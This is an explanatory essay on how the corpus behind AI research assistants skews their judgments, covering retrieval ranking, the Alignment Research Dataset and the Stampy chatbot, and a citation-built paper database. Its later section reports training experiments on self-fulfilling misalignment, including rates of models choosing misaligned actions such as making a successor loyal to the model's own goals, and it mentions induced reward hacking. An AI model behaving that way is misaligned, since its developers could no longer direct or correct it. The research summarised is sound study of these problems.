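# How the makeup of the research literature shapes the judgments of AI research assistants

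## How an AI research assistant gets from documents to a judgment

An AI research assistant is a language-model system that finds, reads and summarises literature, or uses it to propose research. Its output depends on a corpus, which is the collection of documents that its developers trained it on or that it searches when someone asks a question. Every corpus contains more of some kinds of document than others, often because they are easier to get. This matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend and in keeping with human values, because much of the field's research appears on discussion forums, preprint servers and the websites of a few AI companies.

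Suppose a researcher asks an assistant, "Which approach to reducing sycophancy is most promising?" *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a language model endorses a claim, a preference or a user's opinion of their own work when it should correct or qualify it. This definition excludes agreement with a user who happens to be right.

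Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce sycophancy. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) prompt the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in the six models they tested, while a plain instruction not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and could backfire. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) change the training instead, splitting the reward so that giving in to social pressure and ignoring the evidence count as separate faults. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a way to identify the internal features linked to sycophancy and retrain only those. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a way to increase or decrease sycophancy by rescaling the model's internal activity as it runs.

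The makeup of the literature can affect which option the assistant recommends at five points: the model's training data, the searchable index, the ranking of results, the choice of what to read and when to stop, and the written synthesis.

### Training data

A language model's knowledge stays fixed once training ends, so without a search tool, the model answers a question about sycophancy from whatever its training text contained.

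An AI research assistant's judgment about the cause of sycophancy can depend heavily on when its training text ends. In October 2023 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an analysis suggesting that human feedback contributes to sycophancy (listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*). If that is the cause, an obvious remedy is to fix the preference data, the human choices between answers that developers use to train models. Three years later the evidence is less clear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three preference datasets and found that people chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where agreement was appropriate anyway. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that preference data are not consistently more sycophantic than the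 data developers use for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. A model whose training text stops in 2024 was trained without either of these later results.

Two other entries on Anthropic's blog describe experiments on whether training documents change what a model does or asserts. In one, training on documents that merely discuss reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring of a task) led to reward hacking. In the other, researchers trained models on synthetic documents and sometimes succeeded in implanting a genuine belief. These results make it plausible that a surplus of one kind of document affects a model. But both experiments used documents written or chosen for the purpose, and neither measured the effect of an ordinary surplus of forum posts.

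### The searchable index

Many research assistants also use retrieval, the step in which a system searches a corpus and picks out text to read. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives the retrieved text along with the question and uses both to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters. The alignment chatbot from AISafety.info works this way.

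Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks, passages short enough to compare with the question. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length, which can split a thought in two. In the sycophancy case, "reduced to near zero" might land in one chunk and the conditions of the test in the next. An answer can therefore be lost before any search begins. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tried chunks of 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and recorded whether the correct answer survived the cutting.

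Documents that never enter the index are a bigger loss. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in meteorology, where an earlier review had collected 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. Five AI tools searched for the same articles in July and August 2026. The best found 42, and all five together found 57. When the researchers gave two of the tools a university library login and kept the prompt the same, OpenAI's Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79. Some free articles were also hard to reach. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, as it would have blocked a more capable model's. Without the login, Claude Code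 found none of the society's 11 articles.

Users can't easily notice when a paper is missing. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) calls this a "completely silent bias" because the missing paper never comes up for anyone to consider and reject.

In alignment, what an index holds depends heavily on source type, the kind of place a document comes from. Forums publish the fastest. The Alignment Forum publishes posts immediately and relies on readers' ratings instead of referees, though it restricts who may post directly. According to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, about 50 to 100 members could post without review in 2021; others could post on its sister site, LessWrong, or submit work for approval. Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, are nearly as quick. At arXiv, the main one for computer science, volunteers briefly check topic and scholarly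 character, and the vast majority of submissions meet the requirements, according to *Volunteer Moderators*, the site's account of their work. But The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that arXiv now requires survey articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first, after a flood of them, many AI-generated.

Companies choose what to release on their laboratory websites, often release it early, and let anyone read it for free. OpenAI's *Hello World* describes the company's alignment blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. Journals use referees, take longer and often charge for access. The founders of the new Alignment Journal say traditional journals are slow, expensive and often unfamiliar with the field, but they also think informally published work seldom gets deep expert review unless it is very popular.

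Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher released two versions of one sycophancy study. Their July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported that optimising a model for warmth "undermines" its reliability. The version published in *Nature* nine months later, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), reported that warmth "can undermine" performance. An index of preprints would have included the finding sooner and in its stronger form. An index that includes both versions may treat them as separate studies.

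### Ranking

A search can match hundreds of chunks, and the model receives only a few of them. Most systems choose with the help of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (384 of them in *A Systems-Level Analysis*) that places a piece of text as a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. The system embeds the question with the same model and then, as Kim et al. (2026) explain in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, retrieves the *k* chunks most similar to it. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the chunk's vector *c*:

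$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula does not include whether the chunk is true, how good the study was or where it appeared.

Ranking by similarity can also introduce bias. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) documents embedding-based retrievers that favour short texts, early matches and literal overlap over passages that contain the factual evidence. A brief forum post headed "Reducing sycophancy" might well outrank a long article that discusses the same subject in its fifth section but calls it "deference". The model's training data can also affect what is retrieved. Tang and colleagues describe systems in which the model writes a hypothetical answer and the retriever looks for text that resembles it. If that answer concerns preference data, much of the retrieved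 text will too.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) says that a passage misranked at the first stage can "irreversibly bias" the written answer. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites work in which retrieval biased a fair model's output even after every biased document was removed from the corpus. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore treats bias in the model, the corpus and the retrieved documents as separate quantities. The two fairness papers concern social groups, and source types may behave differently, but the same three quantities would be worth measuring.

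### Choosing what to read and when to stop

In a simple system, the designer fixes the steps in advance: search once, pass on the top results, then write. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic retrieval, the model determines at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Deep research agents work this way, in a loop that *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarizes as "plan, retrieve, read, update, and synthesize".

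Each query can then depend on what the earlier ones found. If the first search on sycophancy returns mostly prompting methods, the next query may be about which prompting method works best, and methods that edit a model's internals may never come up. *Don't Stop Early* (2026), a paper on research agents for businesses, warns that early retrieval can pull the process toward "tangential but easily accessible details". Its remedy is to set the research objectives before collecting evidence.

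It is harder to notice when the system stops searching too soon, because it still returns an answer, perhaps a fluent one. The only sure way to learn what another round of searching would have added is to run it.

### The written synthesis

After retrieving documents, the model still has to weigh them. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested this by giving three tools all 102 Spanish-plume articles, of which 18 discussed the subject in substance and 84 mentioned it only in passing. Every tool recognised the 18, but the tools also classed 40 to 79 percent of the passing mentions as substantial. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which synthesis, judged the syntheses largely accurate but found little insight in them.

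An assistant can easily make the same mistake with research on sycophancy. *A Few Bad Neurons* has a short passage on other remedies, including fine-tuning on synthetic data that separates truth from the user's opinion. An assistant that retrieved only this passage could count the paper as new evidence for synthetic data, even though the passage only reports someone else's result.

Numerical results can also be hard to compare. Bhalla and Gligorić report sycophancy near zero on their own measure, while Mohsin and colleagues report a fall of up to 17 points on one form of sycophancy in the SycophancyEval benchmark. The two methods shouldn't be ranked on these figures, because they come from different measures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar complaint about research into the causes of sycophancy, where settings, definitions and graders all vary.

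Some distortion at this stage comes from information about the user rather than from the literature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the query raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An assistant given the profile of a researcher who favours editing model internals might rate that approach more highly, regardless of what is in the corpus.

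### Answers, priorities and confidence

The question "Which approach is most promising?" calls for three kinds of judgment. An answer is a judgment of what is true, such as whether counterfactual prompting lowers sycophancy in the models tested. A priority is a judgment of what is worth doing, such as which method a small team should spend the next year on. Confidence is a judgment of how sure to be of either.

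A lopsided corpus harms an assistant's answers, priorities and confidence to different degrees. An answer can still be right if the corpus includes the one study that settles the question. Priorities are easier to distort because they compare options, and an option missing from the corpus gets no rank. They also depend on the user's resources and goals, so a team that cannot retrain a model has good reason to prefer prompting even if retraining works better. Confidence should depend on the amount of independent evidence, so duplicates or many papers from closely connected researchers can inflate it without changing the answer.

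A tool's skill at one research task is weak evidence of its skill at another. Al Kalbani and colleagues scored tools separately on finding, interpreting, synthesising and proposing research, and no tool was best at all four. They also advise researchers not to take a tool's confidence as a sign that it is right.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few sources, papers or methods take most of the citations or attention. Suppose that 70 percent of the citations in the assistant's reply go to preprints, 20 percent to laboratory websites and 10 percent to journals. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares:

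$$H = 0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54$$

This is the chance that two citations, drawn at random with replacement, come from the same source type. It equals 1 when all citations come from one type and 0.33 when three types have equal shares.

The effective number of sources is the exponential of Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the source of a randomly drawn citation is:

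$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) = \exp(0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230) \approx 2.2$$

The reply is therefore about as varied as one that drew equally on 2.2 source types. The entropy measure is more sensitive to small source types than the Herfindahl index is. If the last 10 percent came from ten source types with 1 percent each, the Herfindahl index would fall only from 0.54 to 0.53, while the effective number would rise from 2.2 to 2.8. Both figures also depend on the choice of categories, since citations that look varied by source type may nearly all trace back to two laboratories.

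Neither measure detects bias, because both would stay the same if the shares of preprints and journals were swapped. An uneven corpus or reply can be appropriate, since some work deserves more attention. A good review of the Spanish plume relies on 18 of the 102 articles, and above all on the four that are specifically about it. Weighting every article equally would lower the concentration, but 82 percent of the review would then go to articles that mention the plume only in passing. Calling a distribution biased requires a separate judgment of how much attention the work merits, such as those meteorologists' hand classification. If most of the good experiments on sycophancy are in preprints, which is likely enough in a field that moves this fast, then 70 percent preprints may be about right.

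## The Alignment Research Dataset and the chatbot built on it

To map the field of AI alignment, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected about 54 million words from papers, forum posts, blogs, talks and wikis (*Understanding AI alignment research*, 2022). They released the collection so that others could build tools on it, and under the name Alignment Research Dataset it became the corpus for the chatbot at AISafety.info. Choices that suited a 2022 survey therefore affect what the chatbot can find.

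### What went into the collection

Kirchner and colleagues counted these documents as alignment research:

| Source | Documents |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Alignment papers on arXiv | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Summaries from the Alignment Newsletter | 420 |
| Reports and papers from outside arXiv | 372 |
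| Books | 23 |

Forum posts make up 35 percent of the total and arXiv papers 12 percent, or about three posts for every paper. This ratio is not a reliable measure of where alignment researchers publish, because the two sources had different entry rules. Kirchner and colleagues took every post on the forum except meetup announcements. They took an arXiv paper only if someone, often from the same community, had already picked it out as alignment research. They started from a bibliography compiled in 2020, then added papers from two other reading lists, papers mentioned in the Alignment Newsletter, and papers they knew of themselves. One of the reading lists was itself an Alignment Forum post.

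The blog figures are an even worse guide to importance, because the team chose blogs they considered relevant and copied each one whole. The website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment theory since long before large language models, supplied 479 articles. Qualia Computing, a blog mostly about consciousness, supplied 278, and DeepMind's safety research blog supplied 10.

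Kirchner and colleagues also collected 28,252 posts from LessWrong, 1,679 AI papers cited by the alignment papers and 1,000 papers on quantum physics to compare with alignment research. In *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee (2023) describe a tool they built as students at McGill University, the predecessor of the AISafety.info chatbot. They indexed all of LessWrong except posts with negative scores, because a passage from an unrelated post sometimes turned out to be useful. LessWrong accounts for 68 percent of the documents that Kirchner and colleagues list, so most of what the tool searched was text originally collected for comparison. The AISafety.info team later limited the LessWrong material to selected posts.

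### The false decline after 2019

In Kirchner and colleagues' plot of their documents by year, the number of alignment papers on arXiv falls sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts keeps rising. The drop occurred because the team relied on the bibliography from 2020 and added far too few newer papers by hand. An assistant asked to describe trends in the field could have mistaken this pattern for a sign that researchers were giving up papers for posts.

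To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. They converted each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to turn the embedding into a score between 0 and 1. Papers that resembled the 707 alignment papers scored high, and papers that resembled the 1,679 cited ones scored low. On the fifth of the papers they had held back for testing, the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75, which means that a random alignment paper scored higher than a random cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier also reliably rejected the quantum physics papers and accepted Alignment Forum posts.

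Finally, they ran the classifier over every paper in arXiv's AI section and kept those that scored above 0.75 (the AUC was also 0.75, by coincidence). This added 4,621 papers. With these included, the decline disappeared, and the number of papers grew about as fast as the number of forum posts.

The explanation for the false decline doesn't depend on the classifier, since a list from 2020 can't include papers from 2021. The rate of growth is less certain. arXiv's AI section was growing quickly, so if the classifier wrongly accepts a fixed share of ordinary AI papers, the number it wrongly accepts will rise every year and look like growth in alignment research. Kirchner and colleagues inspected some papers before choosing the cutoff, but they report no error rate for the 4,621. However, the AUC may understate how good the classifier was. If the old bibliography had missed an alignment paper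 that a listed paper cited, the test counted it as a non-alignment paper, so recognising it lowered the classifier's score.

They also chose the cutoff partly by looking at the scores of forum posts, so those posts helped determine which arXiv papers counted as alignment research.

The new papers shifted the collection from three forum posts for every arXiv paper to five papers for every two posts, although nothing in the field had changed.

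### Theory on the forum, applied work on arXiv

The balance between forum and arXiv matters because the two hold different kinds of research. Kirchner and colleagues grouped the forum posts and arXiv papers by the similarity of their embeddings and named the five groups after looking at their main authors and most common words:

- Alignment foundations (988 documents) tries to put the field's basic concepts on a formal footing.
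- Value alignment (670) is about working out human preferences and keeping AI systems from acting against them.
- Tool alignment (593) deals with systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- Agent alignment (567) deals with systems that act in an environment, usually after reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.
- AI governance (383) covers politics, economics, military questions and ethics.

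Work on foundations, values and governance, which the team classes as theoretical, appeared mostly on the forum, while applied work on agents and tools appeared mostly on arXiv.

Giving a source more weight therefore also gives more weight to the topics it covers. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of forum posts and 20 percent of arXiv papers are theoretical, and the rest are experimental. With 2,138 posts and 707 papers, 65 percent of the documents would be theoretical. Adding the 4,621 papers would lower that to 37 percent. An assistant that recommended the kind of research it encountered most often would switch from theory to experiments because the bibliography had been updated.

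The same thing can happen when a designer tries to improve quality. A designer who distrusts informal posts might reasonably rank the forum below arXiv, and would then lower the ranking of most of the work on alignment foundations without judging it less promising.

It would also push down work by a few particular people. The five most prolific authors in the foundations group are credited with 444 articles, which is 45 percent of the group's articles, or less if they wrote some together. In tool alignment, the top five account for at most 13 percent.

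The grouping is approximate. Kirchner and colleagues say that the choice of five groups is partly subjective. They used abstracts for papers but often had to use the opening paragraphs of forum posts, which don't always have abstracts, so some of the distance between "theory" and "applied" could be a difference in writing style.

### Whether cross-posting prevents bias

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed some lines of research by analysing only the Alignment Forum and arXiv. They think a strong bias is unlikely, because people cross-post or announce many blog posts, reports and newsletters on the forum.

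This is a good argument for blogs. If a researcher posts the same essay on a personal site and on the forum, leaving out the personal site loses very little. The argument is much weaker for papers by people who don't use the forum, because nobody has to announce those papers there. Many papers can go missing. The first version of the collection had 707 from arXiv, and the classifier found 4,621 more. Some of these may have been announced on the forum, and some may not be alignment papers, but the gap is large.

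After adding the new papers, the team redrew its map of the field, and the five groups stayed in distinct regions. This seems to support the team's grouping. But the classifier was trained to find papers like those already in the collection, so it was unlikely to find a kind of alignment research that the collection had missed entirely.

An announcement is also a poor substitute for a paper in a searchable index, because a short post with a link gives the chatbot the main result without the method or most of the caveats.

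Full cross-posts cause the opposite problem, because the same work can enter the index twice. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) released *Alignment Pretraining*, an experiment on training data, both as a preprint and as an Alignment Forum post. Only the forum abstract mentions that later fine-tuning on harmless data removes some of the benefit of safety training. As with the two versions of the warmth study, a chatbot could count these as separate studies. The 2022 collection had some of this duplication from the start, since it included newsletter summaries along with articles they summarise.

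Someone could test the cross-posting argument directly, with little effort, by drawing a few hundred alignment papers from arXiv at random, checking how many have a forum post, and comparing theoretical papers with applied ones. If theoretical papers are cross-posted more often, cross-posting makes the tilt worse. Kirchner and colleagues don't give such a count.

### How the chatbot answers a question

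AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site about existential risk from AI, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or does permanent damage on a similar scale. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started the project, and it had 280 answers online at the time of *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. The chatbot, called Stampy, came later. markov (2023), in *AI Safety Chatbot*, announced a prototype in December 2023. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, with some choices of its own:

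1. The chunks have a fixed length. In AlignmentSearch this was about 220 tokens, which would divide the 2022 collection into roughly 400,000 chunks.
2. The software stores the chunks' embeddings in Pinecone, a database made for this kind of search. The prototype used an embedding model from OpenAI. A later version of the project's instructions, in StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, names one from the company Voyage AI. (StampyAI is the name under which the AISafety.info volunteers publish their code and data.) The index compares vectors by their dot product, which gives the same ranking as the cosine if all the vectors have length 1.
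3. When a question arrives, the site first looks for a human-written answer and shows it if there is one, according to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* The 2023 prototype always generated an answer and suggested human-written ones afterwards.
4. If no written answer matches, the system retrieves the closest chunks, and a language model writes an answer from them with links to the sources. In the prototype this model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, as one of the comments under *AI Safety Chatbot* mentions.

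The prototype offered answers at three levels of difficulty. The levels differed only in their instructions, so a reader who switched to the expert level got a more technical answer based on the same chunks.

The third step limits the influence of the corpus, because users who ask common questions get the judgment of the site's editors, whatever the balance of the dataset. The corpus has the most influence on questions the editors didn't anticipate, where the user also has no answer from the editors to compare with. The links at least let the user check whether a source supports the answer.

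Two smaller choices in AlignmentSearch also treated sources differently. Its builders removed LessWrong posts with negative scores, but they couldn't filter papers this way because papers have no votes. They also attached the author and title to every chunk, so a user who asks for Paul Christiano's view on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can get passages he wrote that don't contain his name. This also makes well-known authors easier to find, because people ask about them by name.

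### Why long documents have an advantage

The system retrieves chunks rather than whole documents, so a long document gets more chances. Suppose a user asks about sycophancy, and the index includes a forum post of 8,800 tokens and a short paper of 2,200 tokens, equally relevant throughout. At 220 tokens per chunk, the post becomes 40 chunks and the paper 10. If each chunk has a 2 percent chance of being among those the system retrieves, and the chances are independent, then a document with *n* chunks appears at least once with probability

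$$P = 1-(1-0.02)^n$$

This gives the post a 55 percent chance of reaching the language model and the paper an 18 percent chance, although no passage in the post is better than those in the paper.

Passages in the same document tend to be about the same thing, so real chunks aren't independent. When the long post matches the question, several of its chunks may match and fill most of the places on the list. Limiting the number of chunks per document would prevent this, but it would lose detail when one document contains the best answer.

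Longer texts have the advantage, whatever their source type. Many papers are longer than most posts, and books are longer still. At the 2022 collection's average of about 1.7 tokens per word, a 100,000-word book becomes about 760 chunks. *Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms*, a labelled collection that draws on the dataset, includes text from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. It also includes a wiki entry, labelled "Unrelated", that defines a mathematical operation. Entries like that produce chunks too, though they shouldn't often match a question about alignment.

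File sizes are a rough guide to which sources have the most chunks in the newer version of the dataset, because the files also contain details such as authors and dates. The files in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* total about 440 megabytes. Papers from arXiv take up 117 megabytes, or 27 percent, more than any other single source. The Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum together take up 165 megabytes, or 38 percent.

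They do suggest a null baseline, the result expected if a system chose at random among the same options. If chunks are in proportion to file size, a chatbot that picked chunks at random would take 38 percent of them from forums. If an audit found the same percentage for the real chatbot, the makeup of the corpus would account for it, and the result would be no evidence that the chatbot's search favours forums.

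### How current the dataset and chatbot are

The prototype's developers planned for software to fetch new articles regularly. These updates don't seem to have lasted, at least for the public dataset. In August 2024, the newest files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, were nine months old. As of November 2024, the code for both the dataset and the chatbot on StampyAI's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had last changed in July.

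In an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the team wrote that "Stampy is about to die" and that they had cut their spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000. They had raised $395 of the $40,000 they wanted, but still planned to finish "an improved chatbot that MIRI is happy with". MIRI's website was the largest blog source in the 2022 collection, so under this plan MIRI would supply many of the documents and also help decide whether the answers were good enough.

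AISafety.info's explanation of the chatbot was still online in March 2026, and the site's home page has a copyright notice for 2022–2026. Volunteers maintain the dataset, and their instructions still described it as "a work in progress" in October 2025. In an undated comment under *AI Safety Chatbot*, a reader reported that the dataset had not been updated and that the chatbot lacked information about some current AI safety sites. In a 2026 discussion of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a commenter wrote that the dataset's code "needs work" but planned to build on it.

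The public files don't show what the chatbot searches today, because the code can add documents to the Pinecone index without anyone uploading them to Hugging Face. If the index is no newer than those files, the chatbot can't retrieve any of the 2026 research on sycophancy, and a user who asks for the most promising remedy will be offered only older ones. This gap may well do more damage than the balance between forums and papers. It is also easy to fix, or at least to disclose by putting the date of the newest document next to each answer.

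### The warning about "doom and existential risk"

The dataset's Hugging Face page, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists 14,271 entries. The maintainers warn there that LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk", and they advise care in training or fine-tuning language models on the dataset.

They don't say how they measured this or what the right weight would be. A collection about AI safety should contain a lot about existential risk, and a user who asks about extinction will want those posts. The overweighting would matter more if someone asked about sycophancy and got mostly posts that treat it as a step towards catastrophe, with little on how to reduce sycophancy.

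The warning is also about training, whereas the chatbot only retrieves from the dataset. But developers train commercial language models on large parts of the web, including forums, so the worry extends well beyond this dataset.

### An experiment on AI-related training text

Tice and colleagues tested the related worry that a model trained on a lot of text about AI systems misbehaving will learn to misbehave. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. The AISafety.info team provided a labelled collection of safety literature for the study.

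The researchers trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including text about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. They replaced the flagged text, about 9 percent of the main training data, with repeats of other text. They trained the third and fourth on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, including invented research papers, news articles and film plots, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The third model's synthetic documents described AI systems choosing a harmful action, while the fourth's described AI systems choosing well in similar situations.

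The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers made no documents for them so they could test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

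The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the most relevant to an ordinary corpus because it shows the effect of text written by people. Filtering out that text lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter removed news, fiction and general discussion of AI along with alignment research, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from forums such as LessWrong.

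The extra documents about misaligned AI had a small effect, and only on the questions they matched. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model. Their error bars cover changes in prompt wording but not chance differences between runs, so the six-point rise is somewhat uncertain. The documents about aligned AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

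The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with aligned-AI documents. The model trained with misaligned-AI documents now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so adding such documents does not reliably make a model behave worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

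OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up with a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 230,000 of the aligned-AI documents, another on as many misaligned-AI documents and a third on neither. They then trained all three on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic tests, where the models held conversations or carried out tasks, the kind of document made no consistent difference. On one benchmark, the copy trained on misaligned-AI documents behaved better than the one trained on aligned-AI documents.

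All these tests measure a model's behavior, not its research judgment. A model might never deceive its developers and still overestimate how many researchers expect a catastrophe, because so many of the documents it learned from predict one. A model that chooses badly in the test's dilemmas might still rank remedies for sycophancy well.

Forum posts would probably also affect a model's output in a different way than the synthetic documents do. The synthetic documents describe an AI system making a choice, and the model then faces a similar choice in the test. Forum posts about interpretability don't usually describe an assistant recommending interpretability. If a surplus of such posts affects recommendations, it more likely does so by making the approach more familiar or by making claims about it seem better established. Tice and colleagues didn't test for this.

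They have released their models, so someone else could have each one rank the same research proposals and judge the same claims, including some with known answers. Models of this size are weak at research, which limits what the test could show. Results from the model trained without AI text would also be hard to interpret, since it might rank proposals differently because it knows less about AI. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained with synthetic documents. Both were trained on the ordinary discussion of AI and about the same amount of extra text, and they differ mainly in whether the AI systems in the extra text behaved well.

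## A database of AI safety papers collected by following citations

The Alignment Research Dataset grew largely out of reading lists and sources that people had picked by hand. In 2026 a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety tried another way to build a corpus: start from some known papers, follow the citations and have Claude do the reading. It took three steps:

1. The author asked Claude to find as many AI safety papers as it could, along with any existing lists of them. This produced about 350 papers, which became the seed set, the documents from which the collection grew.
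2. The author collected every paper that cited at least three of the seed papers. There were about 8,000.
3. Claude picked out the papers it was confident were about AI safety, about 3,000, and read them. For each one it recorded a summary, tags, the authors and the year.

The database held almost 4,000 papers when the author announced it, and readers could submit any that were missing. Claude also scored the papers for novelty, applicability and computing needs, but the author advises against putting much weight on these scores.

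The author wanted records short enough for an AI system to read all of them and decide which papers to read in full. The system then doesn't depend on a ranking of passages. At 200 tokens each, for example, 4,000 records would total 800,000 tokens, which a model could read in a few batches.

The author suspects that most of the papers are not substantive, because academics write them to earn citations and jobs rather than to make AI safer. If that is right, the number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to its importance. The citation rule doesn't filter these papers out, since they can cite the well-known work too.

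### What the database misses

The author says that blog posts and other work without an arXiv version are underrepresented, and that the collection leans towards the papers it started from. Claude's first search found a couple of forum posts, but the author couldn't work out a systematic way to collect more. A later version is supposed to add them, starting from the Alignment Research Dataset, so it may reflect some of the choices made in compiling that dataset.

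Papers from 2020 and 2021 are also scarce, partly because a paper from 2020 can only cite seed papers that already existed. This database could therefore make the field seem to have grown faster than it did, the opposite of the false decline in Kirchner and colleagues' data.

Readers soon found other gaps. The database had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for its work on interpretability. It had most of the papers from Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, but two were missing. A former member of the team commented that the papers' arXiv versions have almost no citations and that the web pages contain many extra results.

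Having few citations would not alone keep a paper out, because the rule counts the papers it cites, not the papers that cite it. But if citations to a seed paper aren't linked to it, the papers that cite it could be left out. If a Transformer Circuits paper is in the seed set and researchers cite its web page, a citation database may not connect those citations to the arXiv version. A new paper that builds on three Transformer Circuits papers could then appear to cite no seed papers.

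### Why the rule favours work close to the seed set

Imagine two communities that both do relevant research. Papers in the first cite five of the 350 seed papers on average, and papers in the second cite 0.5. If each citation is independent of the others, the number of seed papers that a paper cites roughly follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the chance of citing at least three is

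$$P(X\ge 3)=1-e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)$$

| Average number of seed papers cited | Cites at least one | Cites at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 88% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% |

The first community cites the seed papers ten times as often as the second, but its papers are about 60 times as likely to enter the database. If each community had written 1,000 papers, the database would hold about 875 from the first and 14 from the second. An assistant that used it could reasonably conclude that the second community was tiny.

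Lowering the threshold to one citation would admit 39 percent of the second community's papers, but it would also admit many more papers unrelated to safety, which Claude would have to filter out. Adding seed papers from the second community is probably a better fix. If that community's papers cited an average of two new seeds as well as 0.5 old ones, the original threshold would admit 46 percent of them.

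Real citations are unevenly spread across papers, which changes the share of papers included in the database. Suppose that one in ten of the second community's papers cites five seed papers on average and the rest cite none. The average is still 0.5, but 8.8 percent of the papers are now included. These are the papers most engaged with the first community's work, though, so they may not represent what the second community usually does.

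### Whether safety and ethics researchers cite each other

The best-studied divide in this area is between AI safety, which is mostly about keeping capable systems under control, and AI ethics, which is mostly about fairness, accountability and harm to people today.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed, based on the keywords in that author's papers, and mapped the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field.

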